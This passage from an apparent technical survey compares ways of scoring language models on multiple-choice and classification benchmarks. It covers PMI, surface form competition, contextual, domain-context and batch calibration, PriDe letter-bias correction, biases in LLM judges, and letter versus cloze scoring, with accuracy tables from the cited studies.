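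| Parameters | Raw, original | PMI, original | Any of the three, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| 350 million | 67.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| 760 million | 69.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| 13 billion | 79.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| 175 billion | 85.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 |

The results give little support to Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the primary cause of raw scoring's lower accuracy. If it were, removing competition should raise accuracy to about the level of PMI. For the largest model, accuracy instead fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Across the eight models, it rose for four, stayed level for one and fell for three. Flipping raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for PMI on the original questions.

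The claim has a reasonable defence. Flipping makes the sentences clumsier, since "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites and a pronoun can end up before the person it refers to. Holtzman and colleagues use this to explain why PMI did better on the original questions, when in theory it should choose the same answers in both versions. The clumsiness could also have hidden a gain for raw scoring. If it lowered the largest model's accuracy by 5.6 points, the full drop in PMI's accuracy from the original questions to the flipped ones, then removing competition raised raw scoring's accuracy by 4 points. But this calculation assumes that PMI had already removed all the competition from the original questions, which is the point in dispute.

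Even a clear rise wouldn't have shown that competition between synonyms was the cause, because scoring the question instead of the answer also removes the effects of the answer's length, the rarity of its words and its prior probability. The 2023 study that supplied the measure of surface form competition described earlier also found that reducing this competition does not always improve accuracy.

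### Rare answers and shared answers

Holtzman and colleagues use the term "surface form competition" for two separate effects. First, a model divides the probability of an idea among the ways of saying it. Second, some answers are improbable even without the question, whether or not they have synonyms.

Raw scoring can treat "Tuvalu" unfairly because the name is rare, even though it has hardly any rival wordings. "United States" can also be scored unfairly because it has many rivals, although the country comes up so often that each of its names is fairly common.

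The earlier split of an answer's probability into concept and wording separates the two effects. With $k$ for the concept, the PMI score becomes

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)} = \log \frac{P(k \mid x)}{P(k \mid d)} + \log \frac{P(y \mid k, x)}{P(y \mid k, d)}$$

The last term compares the wording's share with and without the question. If "whirlpool bath" gets the same small share of all mentions of baths in both cases, the term is zero, and PMI has completely removed the competition between synonyms. The first term shows that PMI also divides by $P(k \mid d)$, the prior probability of the concept, which does not depend on wording.

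In the bath example, this second division nearly undoes the first. Given the question, the model assigned baths of all kinds a total probability of 0.46, 23 times that of a puddle. But the invented baselines imply that baths are also about 18 times as likely as puddles without the question, which reduces the lead to a factor of 1.25. If baths were 25 times as likely without the question, PMI would choose the puddle, even though the bath was no longer penalized for its wording.

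To correct only for synonyms, an evaluator would add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each option, without adjusting for the concept's prior. This requires a full list of the wordings, which nobody can complete for a long answer. PMI is attractive in practice because it doesn't require such a list.

The distinction also affects what the classification results mean. On SST-2, every review has the same two labels and, with a fixed domain premise, the same two baselines, so PMI adds a constant to each label's score. This only moves the cut-off between positive and negative, but it raised the largest model's accuracy from 63.6% to 71.4%. The shift corrects for anything that makes one label more probable in general, so we can't tell from the gain whether synonyms were responsible. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) fits a similar adjustment using content-free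 inputs.

### Choosing a correction for each test

PMI helps on some tests and hurts on others, and it always requires extra computation. Gu and colleagues therefore choose a correction for each test in their OLMES standard. They ran 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using cloze scoring, and counted how often each method gave the highest accuracy. For PMI, they computed each answer's baseline probability after the word "Answer:".

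PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, for ten on the harder part of ARC and for eight on CommonsenseQA. OLMES uses it for these three tests. Gu and colleagues argue that the answers in these tests tend to contain unexpected words, and give the whirlpool bath as an example. On HellaSwag and the easier part of ARC, PMI was best for none of the models, and OLMES divides by the number of characters instead. The failures that Holtzman and colleagues found on these two tests recurred in a later set of models.

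On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, PMI was the best method for eight of the 15 models. OLMES still divides by character count there, because the results were close and PMI takes more computation. This lowers scores by an average of 0.4 points compared with choosing the best method for each model.

OLMES applies no correction to BoolQ. Gu and colleagues accept that PMI could offset a model's general preference for "yes" or "no", but they argue that a model should be able to produce such common words without help, especially after five worked examples that include both. Dividing by characters would in principle make things worse, since "yes" would gain from having one more letter than "no". OLMES therefore treats a leaning towards "yes" as the model's mistake, but a leaning towards "bathtub" as a fault of the scoring method. This distinction depends on a judgment about what the test should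 measure, which can't be made from accuracy figures alone.

WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun or blank refers to, needs no correction because its options change only the prompt, as in COPA Flipped. The continuation stays the same, so every method gives the same ranking.

A scoring method can give high accuracy without reliably showing which models are better. Qian and colleagues judged raw scoring, division by characters and PMI by the criteria they had used for cloze and letter scoring, rather than by accuracy. In their two-billion-parameter models, PMI won 66% of its comparisons on separating models from chance, the best of the three methods, but only 18% on whether scores rose steadily during training, the worst.

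PMI's win rate on separating models from chance fell to 17% for three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Dividing by the number of characters was the best overall choice at both scales, though its advantage for the small models was slight. The comparison used only three large models, left out French, and covered only five of the Spanish tests. Still, a developer who uses PMI to follow a model through training should expect a noisier curve.

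Even with PMI, strong models score much lower with cloze scoring than with letter scoring. On the harder part of ARC, Gu and colleagues measured 69.0% for Llama 3 70B with cloze scoring and PMI, and 93.7% with letter scoring. OLMES runs both formats and reports the higher result, so it often leaves out the PMI result for strong models.

### PMI in recent research

PMI remains common where researchers train small or unusual models. *Dual-Objective Language Models* (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025) compares two training objectives by training 50 models of 470 million parameters each. It follows the OLMES corrections in cloze format and uses raw scores for BLiMP, a paired-completion test that OLMES does not cover.

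*SwaFlow* (2026) applies PMI to flow language models, which recover text from noise instead of predicting one token after another. Its baseline replaces every token of the prompt with a newline and keeps the answer's length, position and random noise the same. Subtracting the baseline score cancels the general ease of recovering each token from noise, which would otherwise dominate the scores. This confound comes from how the model works, so the case for subtracting it is unusually clear. But the paper does not apply the PMI correction to the conventional models in the same comparison, and on a test such as OpenBookQA or HellaSwag, that difference alone could move accuracy by many points.

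Researchers can also influence their results through their choice of scoring method. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) mixes PMI with the plain conditional score and searches for the best weights for each language and task, sometimes dropping PMI entirely. It then applies the settings found for its own models to two rival methods, though these settings may not suit the rivals as well.

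*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by making PMI its main score "because it was fixed in advance, never because it wins". This matters because the three scoring rules it compared selected the same option only about 58% to 63% of the time.

### Normalized Probability Shift by the Question

PMI has a built-in tilt towards rare answers. A log-likelihood can't rise above zero, so a question can add at most 10 to an answer with a baseline of −10, but only 5.5 to one with a baseline of −5.5. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, divide the gain by this maximum. They call the result Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

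$$\text{NPSQ}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x, r) - \log P(y \mid r)}{-\log P(y \mid r)} = 1 - \frac{\log P(y \mid x, r)}{\log P(y \mid r)}$$

Here $r$ is the rest of the prompt, including the list of options if there is one. A score of 1 means the question makes the answer certain, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative score means it makes the answer less probable.

In the first worked example, answer A went from −10 to −6 and answer B from −5.5 to −5. Their NPSQ scores are 0.4 and 0.09, so A still ranks higher. If a third answer, C, goes from −4 to −1, PMI ranks A above C, with a gain of 4 against 3, but NPSQ ranks C above A, at 0.75 against 0.4. Given the question, C is about 148 times as probable as A, so NPSQ's ranking seems more sensible here.

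Cho and colleagues designed the score to reduce what they call choice sensitivity. They take the two options with the highest scores and split the gap between them into the part present without the question and the part the question adds. If the first part is larger, they count the decision as driven by the choices. For example, B's raw lead over A is 1 because B leads by 4.5 without the question and the question reduces that lead by 3.5.

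They measured this in models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The choices accounted for about 50% to 60% of decisions with cloze scoring, and 20% to 40% when the prompt listed the options. Dividing by length did not reduce these shares and sometimes raised them. Larger models generally had lower shares with cloze scoring. By definition, NPSQ has no choice sensitivity, because every answer scores zero when the question is missing.

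A more demanding test replaced one wrong option with an irrelevant text. With raw cloze scoring on HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B chose the ending "Hello, everyone." for 93% of the passages, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. A longer greeting similarly harmed length-normalised scoring on the harder part of ARC, where it received 41% of the choices. Under NPSQ, fewer than 0.2% of choices went to either greeting.

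The results were less clear-cut when the prompt listed the options and text inserted in one of them told the model to ignore the others. On MMLU with letter scoring, the altered option received 27% of choices under raw scoring and 10% under NPSQ. Mistral's accuracy dropped noticeably even with NPSQ. Changing one listed option changes the prompt for all of them, so the baseline no longer isolates the new text.

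These experiments show that irrelevant text can easily score well on raw likelihood, but they are a weak test of what NPSQ adds. Cho and colleagues compared NPSQ with raw and length-normalised scoring but not with PMI, which would also give a low score to a greeting that the question does not make more likely. The inserted texts are also fluent and irrelevant, which is the kind that subtraction handles best.

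The opposite kind of wrong answer would be harder for subtraction to handle. In a slide about a man who takes a loaf out of the oven, Cho and colleagues include the ending "He folds the bread into a laptop and checks his email." The passage's mention of bread probably makes that ending much more likely than it would be without the passage, and subtracting the ending's prior log probability removes the penalty for its being absurd to begin with.

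Compared with the usual scores, NPSQ raised accuracy in cloze format and slightly lowered it when the prompt listed the options. This may be because decisions driven by the choices were right less often in cloze format. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, they were right 32% of the time under raw cloze scoring, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 60% of the time with letter scoring.

Cho and colleagues do not count such successes as understanding the question. A badly written test can give its answers away through the options, but a model may also reject an option for stating something false. NPSQ subtracts the benefit in both cases, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between them.

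## The view that bias can be measured on inputs without content

To compute a PMI score, an evaluator removes the question and measures how probable the answer is without it. A related method keeps the whole prompt, including its instructions and worked examples, and replaces only the item being judged with something that contains no evidence. If the model still favours one label, the preference must come from the prompt or the model, and the evaluator can subtract it. Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a weighing scale. The method suits tasks with a short, fixed list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", the letters A to D, or a judge's scores from 1 to 5.

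### Three biases in GPT-3's labels

Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews as examples in its prompt and had it label other reviews. Changing only the order of the examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They traced this instability to three biases. Majority label bias is the tendency to repeat the most frequent label among the worked examples. On a test of factual recall, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt and can outweigh majority label bias. When three quarters of the examples were positive but the last was negative, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. Common token bias favours labels common in the training text. On a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted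 "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases mostly shifted all of the model's scores in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too much probability to "positive" for nearly every review. Its scores still separated good reviews from bad ones, so requiring a probability of 0.68 for "positive", instead of 0.5, gave an accuracy of 94%.

### Contextual calibration

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled data. Contextual calibration estimates it from a content-free input such as "N/A". If $C$ is the fixed part of the prompt and $x$ is the real input, the corrected probability of a label $y$ is proportional to

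$$\frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}$$

Suppose the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on the content-free input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real one. Dividing the real probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to sum to one, these become about 0.39 and 0.61, so the second label now scores higher. The same division always makes the two labels equal on the content-free input itself. Taking logarithms turns the division into baseline subtraction at full weight, with "no content" as the counter-hypothesis.

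Zhao and colleagues averaged the baseline over three inputs: "N/A", a masking symbol and an empty string. They tested the method with five random sets of worked examples. These are the accuracies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with four examples in the prompt, with the standard deviation across the five sets:

| Test | Uncorrected | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
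| TREC (question types) | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| CB (entailment, three labels) | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| RTE (entailment, two labels) | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 86.9 ± 4.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |

The smaller spread matters as much as the higher averages, because an evaluator who uses only one prompt is less likely to get a misleading result. There was little room for improvement where the model was already accurate. With eight examples on SST-2, the correction lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 95.3%.

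On AGNews, the researchers also used labelled data to find the best possible rescaling of the labels, and contextual calibration came close to it. This is good evidence that the bias on "N/A" was nearly the same as the bias on the AGNews stories.

The choice of placeholder still affected accuracy. On SST-2 with one worked example, uncorrected accuracy was 66.5%. Calibrating with "the" raised it to 69.1%, with "N/A" to 74.2%, and with "the man." to 79.4%. Truly neutral inputs would all have given the same result.

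### Contextual calibration and PMI

When every item has the same labels, contextual calibration and PMI differ mainly in the text used to compute the baseline. Contextual calibration replaces the input with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the prompt, while PMI uses only a short domain premise.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the two on GPT-3 without worked examples, but they copied the calibration results from Zhao and colleagues instead of rerunning them. The two groups' uncorrected accuracies differ, presumably because their prompts did. For the largest model:

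| Test | Uncorrected (Holtzman) | PMI | Uncorrected (Zhao) | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| CB | 48.2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 48.2 |

Contextual calibration has the higher accuracy on SST-2, but PMI has the larger gain, 7.8 points against 4.2. On CB, PMI has the higher accuracy but the smaller gain, 1.8 points against 17.8. PMI leads on both measures only on RTE. These figures can't show which baseline is better.

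### What counts as neutral

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, argue that measuring bias on "N/A" misses domain-label bias, which comes from the subject matter of the text. Medical notes mostly describe ill people, so ordinary medical vocabulary may make a model more likely to predict "sick" regardless of what is in the note.

In a test for detecting hate speech in tweets, the two labels, "hate" and "neutral", were nearly balanced. The six-billion-parameter model GPT-J favoured neither label when given random English words, but it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets.

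Domain-context calibration uses scrambled text from the task as the content-free input. The evaluator draws words at random from the unlabelled test texts until the result is as long as an average text, repeats this 20 times, and averages each label's probability. The evaluator then divides each label's probability on a real input by that label's average, as before. Across 24 datasets, the method improved average F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, with the largest gains where domain-label bias was largest.

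On three tweet datasets with a strong domain-label bias, calibration raised or lowered GPT-3's score depending on the placeholder. Without worked examples, the average F1 was 51.5 uncorrected, 36.2 with contextual calibration and 61.4 with domain-context calibration, which uses scrambled tweets as the placeholder. The problem remained with 16 examples, where the average was 48.0 uncorrected and 63.1 with domain-context calibration.

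Fei and colleagues also found that "N/A" is not neutral even for film reviews. Calibrating GPT-J with it skewed predictions towards "positive", which implies that the model's prediction for "N/A" itself leaned somewhat negative. A single random English word worked better on average across the datasets.

In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied tasks whose inputs have two parts, such as QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both parts are "N/A", they match perfectly, and a model may take the match as evidence that the second follows from the first. They suspect that the random words in scrambled text can also form accidental relations. Given one worked example for each of QNLI's two labels, a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 81.2% without correction, 56.9% with contextual calibration and 65.6% with domain-context calibration.

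The accuracy loss is clear, but the explanation for it is incomplete. A baseline that leans towards "entailment" should push the corrected predictions away from that label, yet Zhou and colleagues describe them as leaning towards it.

Their alternative, batch calibration, does without artificial inputs. The evaluator averages each label's probability over a batch of real test items and divides by that average. This needs no extra runs of the model, and about ten unlabelled items were enough for strong results. Average accuracy over 13 tests was as follows:

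| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

However, a baseline averaged over real items reflects their content as well as the model's bias. Suppose 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive and the model judges them well, so that its average probabilities are 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". A review with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 then gets corrected scores of 0.85/0.9 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 for "negative", so the correction changes its label from "positive", which was probably correct, to "negative". The method implicitly assumes that the labels are about equally common. An item's corrected label also depends on which other items are in the batch.

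Batch calibration lowered accuracy in some cases. PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.4% on one paraphrase test and from 82.6% to 79.6% on another. When labelled data are available, Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing a weight for the correction instead of always subtracting the correction in full. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, choosing the weight raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3% and accuracy on CB from 75.0% to 83.9%.

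### PriDe and the letters A to D

In letter scoring, the evaluator can measure a label preference on real questions without assuming anything about how often each label is correct. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, do this by reordering the options.

On 1,000 questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving every right answer on the MMLU test to A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

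Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option beside it. The evaluator rotates the options so that every option appears once beside every letter. Averaging a letter's log-probability over the rotations then gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P(d \mid q, x^{I}) = \log P_{\text{prior}}(d \mid q) + \text{constant}$$

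where $d$ is the letter, $q$ is the question and $x^I$ is the list of $n$ options in rotation $I$. The options contribute the same amount to every letter's average, so any difference between the averages must come from the letters.

Take the earlier question about the Earth's core, with only iron and basalt as options:

| A | B | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iron | basalt | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| basalt | iron | 0.60 | 0.40 |

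The model picks A both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Averaging the logarithms gives A a prior of 0.75 and B a prior of 0.25. Dividing the second row by this prior gives 0.8 for basalt and 1.6 for iron. Iron now scores twice as high as basalt in both arrangements.

Rotating the options for every question would take four or five times as much computation. PriDe rotates them only for a small sample, averages the priors, and applies the average to the remaining questions, which need only one run each. Zheng and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the right answer. With a 5% sample, PriDe reduced this deviation by an average of 5.6 points for 20 models on the harder part of ARC and by 6.9 points on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points, respectively.

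Rotating every question and averaging the predictions raised accuracy by much more, 5.7 and 7.9 points. But the researchers suggest that this works partly like combining the predictions of several models, so only some of the larger gain comes from removing bias.

A PriDe prior estimated on one subject usually reduced the bias on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the prior. Llama-30B was biased against option C without examples and towards it with five, so an evaluator has to measure the prior again for each prompt format. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) aims to train the bias out of the model, but it still describes and applies PriDe, fitting it on a small unlabelled sample.

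### A judge's favourite numbers

Prompted judges that return a score may similarly favour certain numbers whatever text they are rating. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this preference by telling the judge to pick a number at random. A perfectly random choice would give every number the same probability, so they treat any departure from that as bias.

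They generated 100 wordings of the request and kept the ten that the judge found most probable. Averaging over these gives each number $y$ a probability $P_{\text{random}}(y)$. The correction added to the number's raw score is

$$\lambda \left[\log \frac{1}{K} - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)\right]$$

where $K$ is the count of possible scores and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen on separate data with human ratings. Suppose a judge uses a scale from 0 to 4, and picks 4 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.1 when told to choose at random. At full weight, the correction halves the weight of 4 and doubles that of 3, so a score of 3 becomes four times as probable relative to 4 as it was before.

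One version of the method uses the plain request, and another puts the instructions for the rating task in front of it. Asato and colleagues tested both with five judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Random number | Random number with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of responses | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
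| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

Asato and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones, but contextual calibration has the higher average on two of the four tasks. On sentence similarity, most of the gain comes from one judge, Llama, whose correlation rose from 7.5 to 47.0. The other four judges average 77.6 with the task-specific version and 77.3 with contextual calibration.

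The helpfulness task casts doubt on the central assumption. Human raters gave 4 more often than any other score, while four of the five judges gave 3 to most responses. An effective correction would have lowered the probability of 3. But the judges rarely picked 3 when told to choose at random, so the correction raised its probability further. Asato and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability. A simpler explanation is that choosing a random number and rating a response are different tasks, and the judges were biased toward different scores in each.

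Their own measurements support this reading. Adding the task instructions to the request considerably changed the judges' preferences for particular numbers, and for two judges so did changing the range of scores. Another method uses a second model to correct for the effect of the range. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that even small edits to a judge's prompt can change its scores. They kept the responses the same and either reordered the descriptions of the scores or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores, depending on the edit and the dataset. If a judge's biases depend this much on the wording around the text, they may well depend on the text too.

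### Judges with nothing to choose between

A natural content-free test for judges that compare two responses is to show them the same response twice, where the right verdict is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call any other verdict dark current, after the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. Their protocol measures dark current but does not subtract it, and separately checks whether the judge can recognise a better response.

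A judge's measured bias can depend on the input used to measure it. In an early experiment, three judges compared 40 pairs of empty responses, 40 pairs containing only spaces, and 40 pairs of identical real texts. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 blank pairs and in none of the pairs with real text. Pooling the results would give a false preference rate of 67%, which describes neither situation. Each blank set repeated a single prompt 40 times, so the 80 blank results amount to two observations. Still, a correction based on Llama's behaviour with blank responses would have corrected for a preference it did not show on identical real texts.

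The main study used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies a better and a worse response to each prompt. Usami and colleagues showed two Qwen judges the better response twice, then paired it with a worse one of similar length. Each judge worked under a neutral and a strict instruction. None of the four combinations produced a false preference in 102 trials, which under the paper's assumptions puts the true rate below about 3%. The judges' ability to pick the better response varied widely:

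| Judge | Instruction | False preferences | Picked the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% |

A judge that always declares a tie would show no bias on inputs without content, but it would be useless. Qwen2.5-32B moved in that direction under the strict instruction. In 204 comparisons, its ties rose from 1 to 67, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. If one unreadable verdict is counted as wrong, the strict instruction does better only when a tie is penalized less than about 27% as much as a wrong choice.

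When the researchers gave the same items to gpt-oss-120b with the neutral instruction, it picked the better response 89.2% of the time but showed two false preferences. With so few trials, they could not rule out that the rate of such preferences exceeded their 5% limit. In a larger study of 485 items, another Qwen judge had no false preferences and passed the overall test of ability under both instructions. But under the strict instruction, it agreed with the benchmark in only 58 of 154 comparisons on prompts that demand precise instruction-following.

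A model can also show no position bias on identical texts and still show it on different ones. In the early experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of differently worded responses that met the same list of requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, which had declared a tie for every pair of identical texts, picked a winner every time. In 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different response each time. Subtracting the preference measured on identical texts would not have changed this bias.

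Newer judges did better on a stricter version of this test. The researchers wrote 96 small programming problems, each with two correct solutions that differed in their code, and checked every permitted input to confirm that both solutions gave the same outputs. Three judges declared a tie for all 96 pairs in both orders, and all three reliably preferred a correct solution to a faulty one. However, the problems came from only eight simple templates, and it is much harder to establish that two pieces of ordinary prose are equal.

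*Judging the Judges* (2026) tries to get closer to ordinary prose by changing one suspected source of bias at a time. It treats a tie as the right verdict for identical responses, for a response and a longer version of it, and for plain text and the same kind of text with formatting. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the response that the suspected bias would favour minus the share for the other response. These pairs contain real content, but the right verdict is less certain because a longer response may be better. The formatted response also always comes first in the generated set, so unless the evaluator swaps the order, a judge biased towards the first response will appear biased towards formatting.

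## The view that a model should be asked for a verdict instead

All the corrections described so far try to remove bias from the probability of an answer's text. On this view, an evaluator can avoid the bias, and the need to subtract a baseline, by prompting the model for a verdict instead. If the prompt lists the options and the model only has to name one, "whirlpool bath" no longer loses probability to "bathtub". If the prompt asks for a rating, a long or unusually worded answer can still get a high one.

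### The case for letters

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argue that cloze scoring uses the probability of a sentence as if it were the probability that the sentence is the right answer. Suppose a test asks which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. The right one is in Shakespeare's English, which is rare in modern text, so a model may give it a low probability even if it has learned where the line comes from. With letter scoring, the model only has to produce "B", so the wording of the quotation no longer affects the score directly.

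A question with four options also takes only one run of the model with letters, compared with four for raw cloze scoring and eight for PMI. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a normalisation method, and the model can compare the options before picking one.

All this depends on the model connecting each letter with the text beside it, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding. In one of their examples, GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it still chose A.

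To measure symbol binding, they put the options of each question in every order and recorded how often the model picked its most frequent answer. On four-option questions, a model that always picks A scores 25%, the lowest possible result, and a model whose answer doesn't depend on the order scores 100%. On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 and a smaller version of InstructGPT scored close to 25%. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further on code to make Codex, and on following instructions to make InstructGPT. Codex and the largest InstructGPT scored about twice as high as GPT-3 itself.

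The benefit of letters followed the same pattern. These are accuracies with five worked examples in the prompt, in per cent:

| Test | Model | Raw | Divided by tokens | PMI | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Codex | 43.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | GPT-3 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 70.8 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | Codex | 80.8 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
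| RACE-m (reading) | GPT-3 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 50.2 |
| RACE-m (reading) | Codex | 63.4 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 89.2 |

GPT-3 scored higher with the best cloze method than with letter scoring on every test, while Codex scored 13 to 22 points higher with letter scoring. The further training raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by 8 points with PMI and by 42 points with letter scoring, so it mostly improved the model's ability to use the letter format. Across 20 datasets, Codex did better with letter scoring than with cloze scoring on 16, and the average gap was 9.7 points.

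This is strong evidence that cloze scoring can underestimate a capable model, even after correction. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from removing the effects of wording, because letter scoring also puts the alternatives in the prompt. A model can then find the right answer by ruling out three bad options, even if it couldn't produce that answer unaided.

### How much probability the listed answers receive

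*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, by Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, tests the part of this argument that concerns rival wordings. Nobody can list every rival wording, but an evaluator can easily add up the probabilities of the listed answers, a total the paper calls the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA:

$$\text{PMA} = \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x)$$

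Here $L$ is the set of listed answers and $x$ is the prompt. All probabilities sum to one, so the rival wordings can share at most what is left:

$$0 \le \text{surface form competition} \le 1 - \text{PMA}$$

The bound assumes that no listed answer is the beginning of another. It also shows when competition can't have changed the model's choice. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two most probable options, the choice is safe whenever

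$$1 - \text{PMA} < P(\ell_1 \mid x) - P(\ell_2 \mid x)$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45. In the earlier version of this example, the two options had probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, so the leftover probability was far larger than the gap between them, and competition could easily have decided the result.

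Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three base models, trained only to predict the next token, and three models tuned further to follow instructions. They used OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and part of MMLU with three kinds of prompt: cloze, lettered, and the hybrid form, which shows the options as a plain list. With one worked example and lettered options, PMA was close to 100% for all six models. With just two worked examples that showed the options, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices on any test.

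Most of this effect comes from the list of options. On MMLU without worked examples, showing a model only the options raised average PMA from 0% to 67% and accuracy by 6 points. Adding the question raised PMA by only 3 more points but accuracy by 12 more. The list makes the wordings of the options probable, while the question mainly changes their probabilities relative to each other.

### What this does to the competition hypothesis

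If competition between wordings were the main cause of low scores, accuracy should rise as PMA approaches 100%. It did for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the two strongest models. The larger GPT-3 base model and its instruction-tuned version did about equally well with all three prompts. The smaller GPT-3 model and OPT-30B were most accurate with the prompt that contained only the question, which gave the lowest PMA. On MMLU, the rank correlation between PMA and accuracy was −0.84 for both of these models and close to 1 for the two strongest.

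A defender of the hypothesis can reply that letters remove competition but add a new task, symbol binding, at which weak models fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain list has no letters and still gave the weaker models no advantage over the question alone. Better evidence comes from adding more worked examples to the same kind of prompt, which raised PMA but barely changed accuracy.

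A limitation of the bound supports the same conclusion. Probability outside the listed answers need not belong to their synonyms. A model given only a question may assign it to a line break, a remark about the question or an unlisted answer with a different meaning. Moving this probability onto the options raises PMA without removing any competition. These results therefore don't show whether competition was small from the start or large but mostly harmless. In either case, it can't explain most of the weaker models' low accuracy.

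In these tests, PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but usually lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models when it did. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend cloze scoring with PMI for base models, and lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned ones. The second recommendation rests on few models, and FLAN-T5 had been trained on two of the three tests. But it matches the results for Codex, and it would limit PMI to models that can't yet use lettered options, the better format.

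### What the first token leaves out

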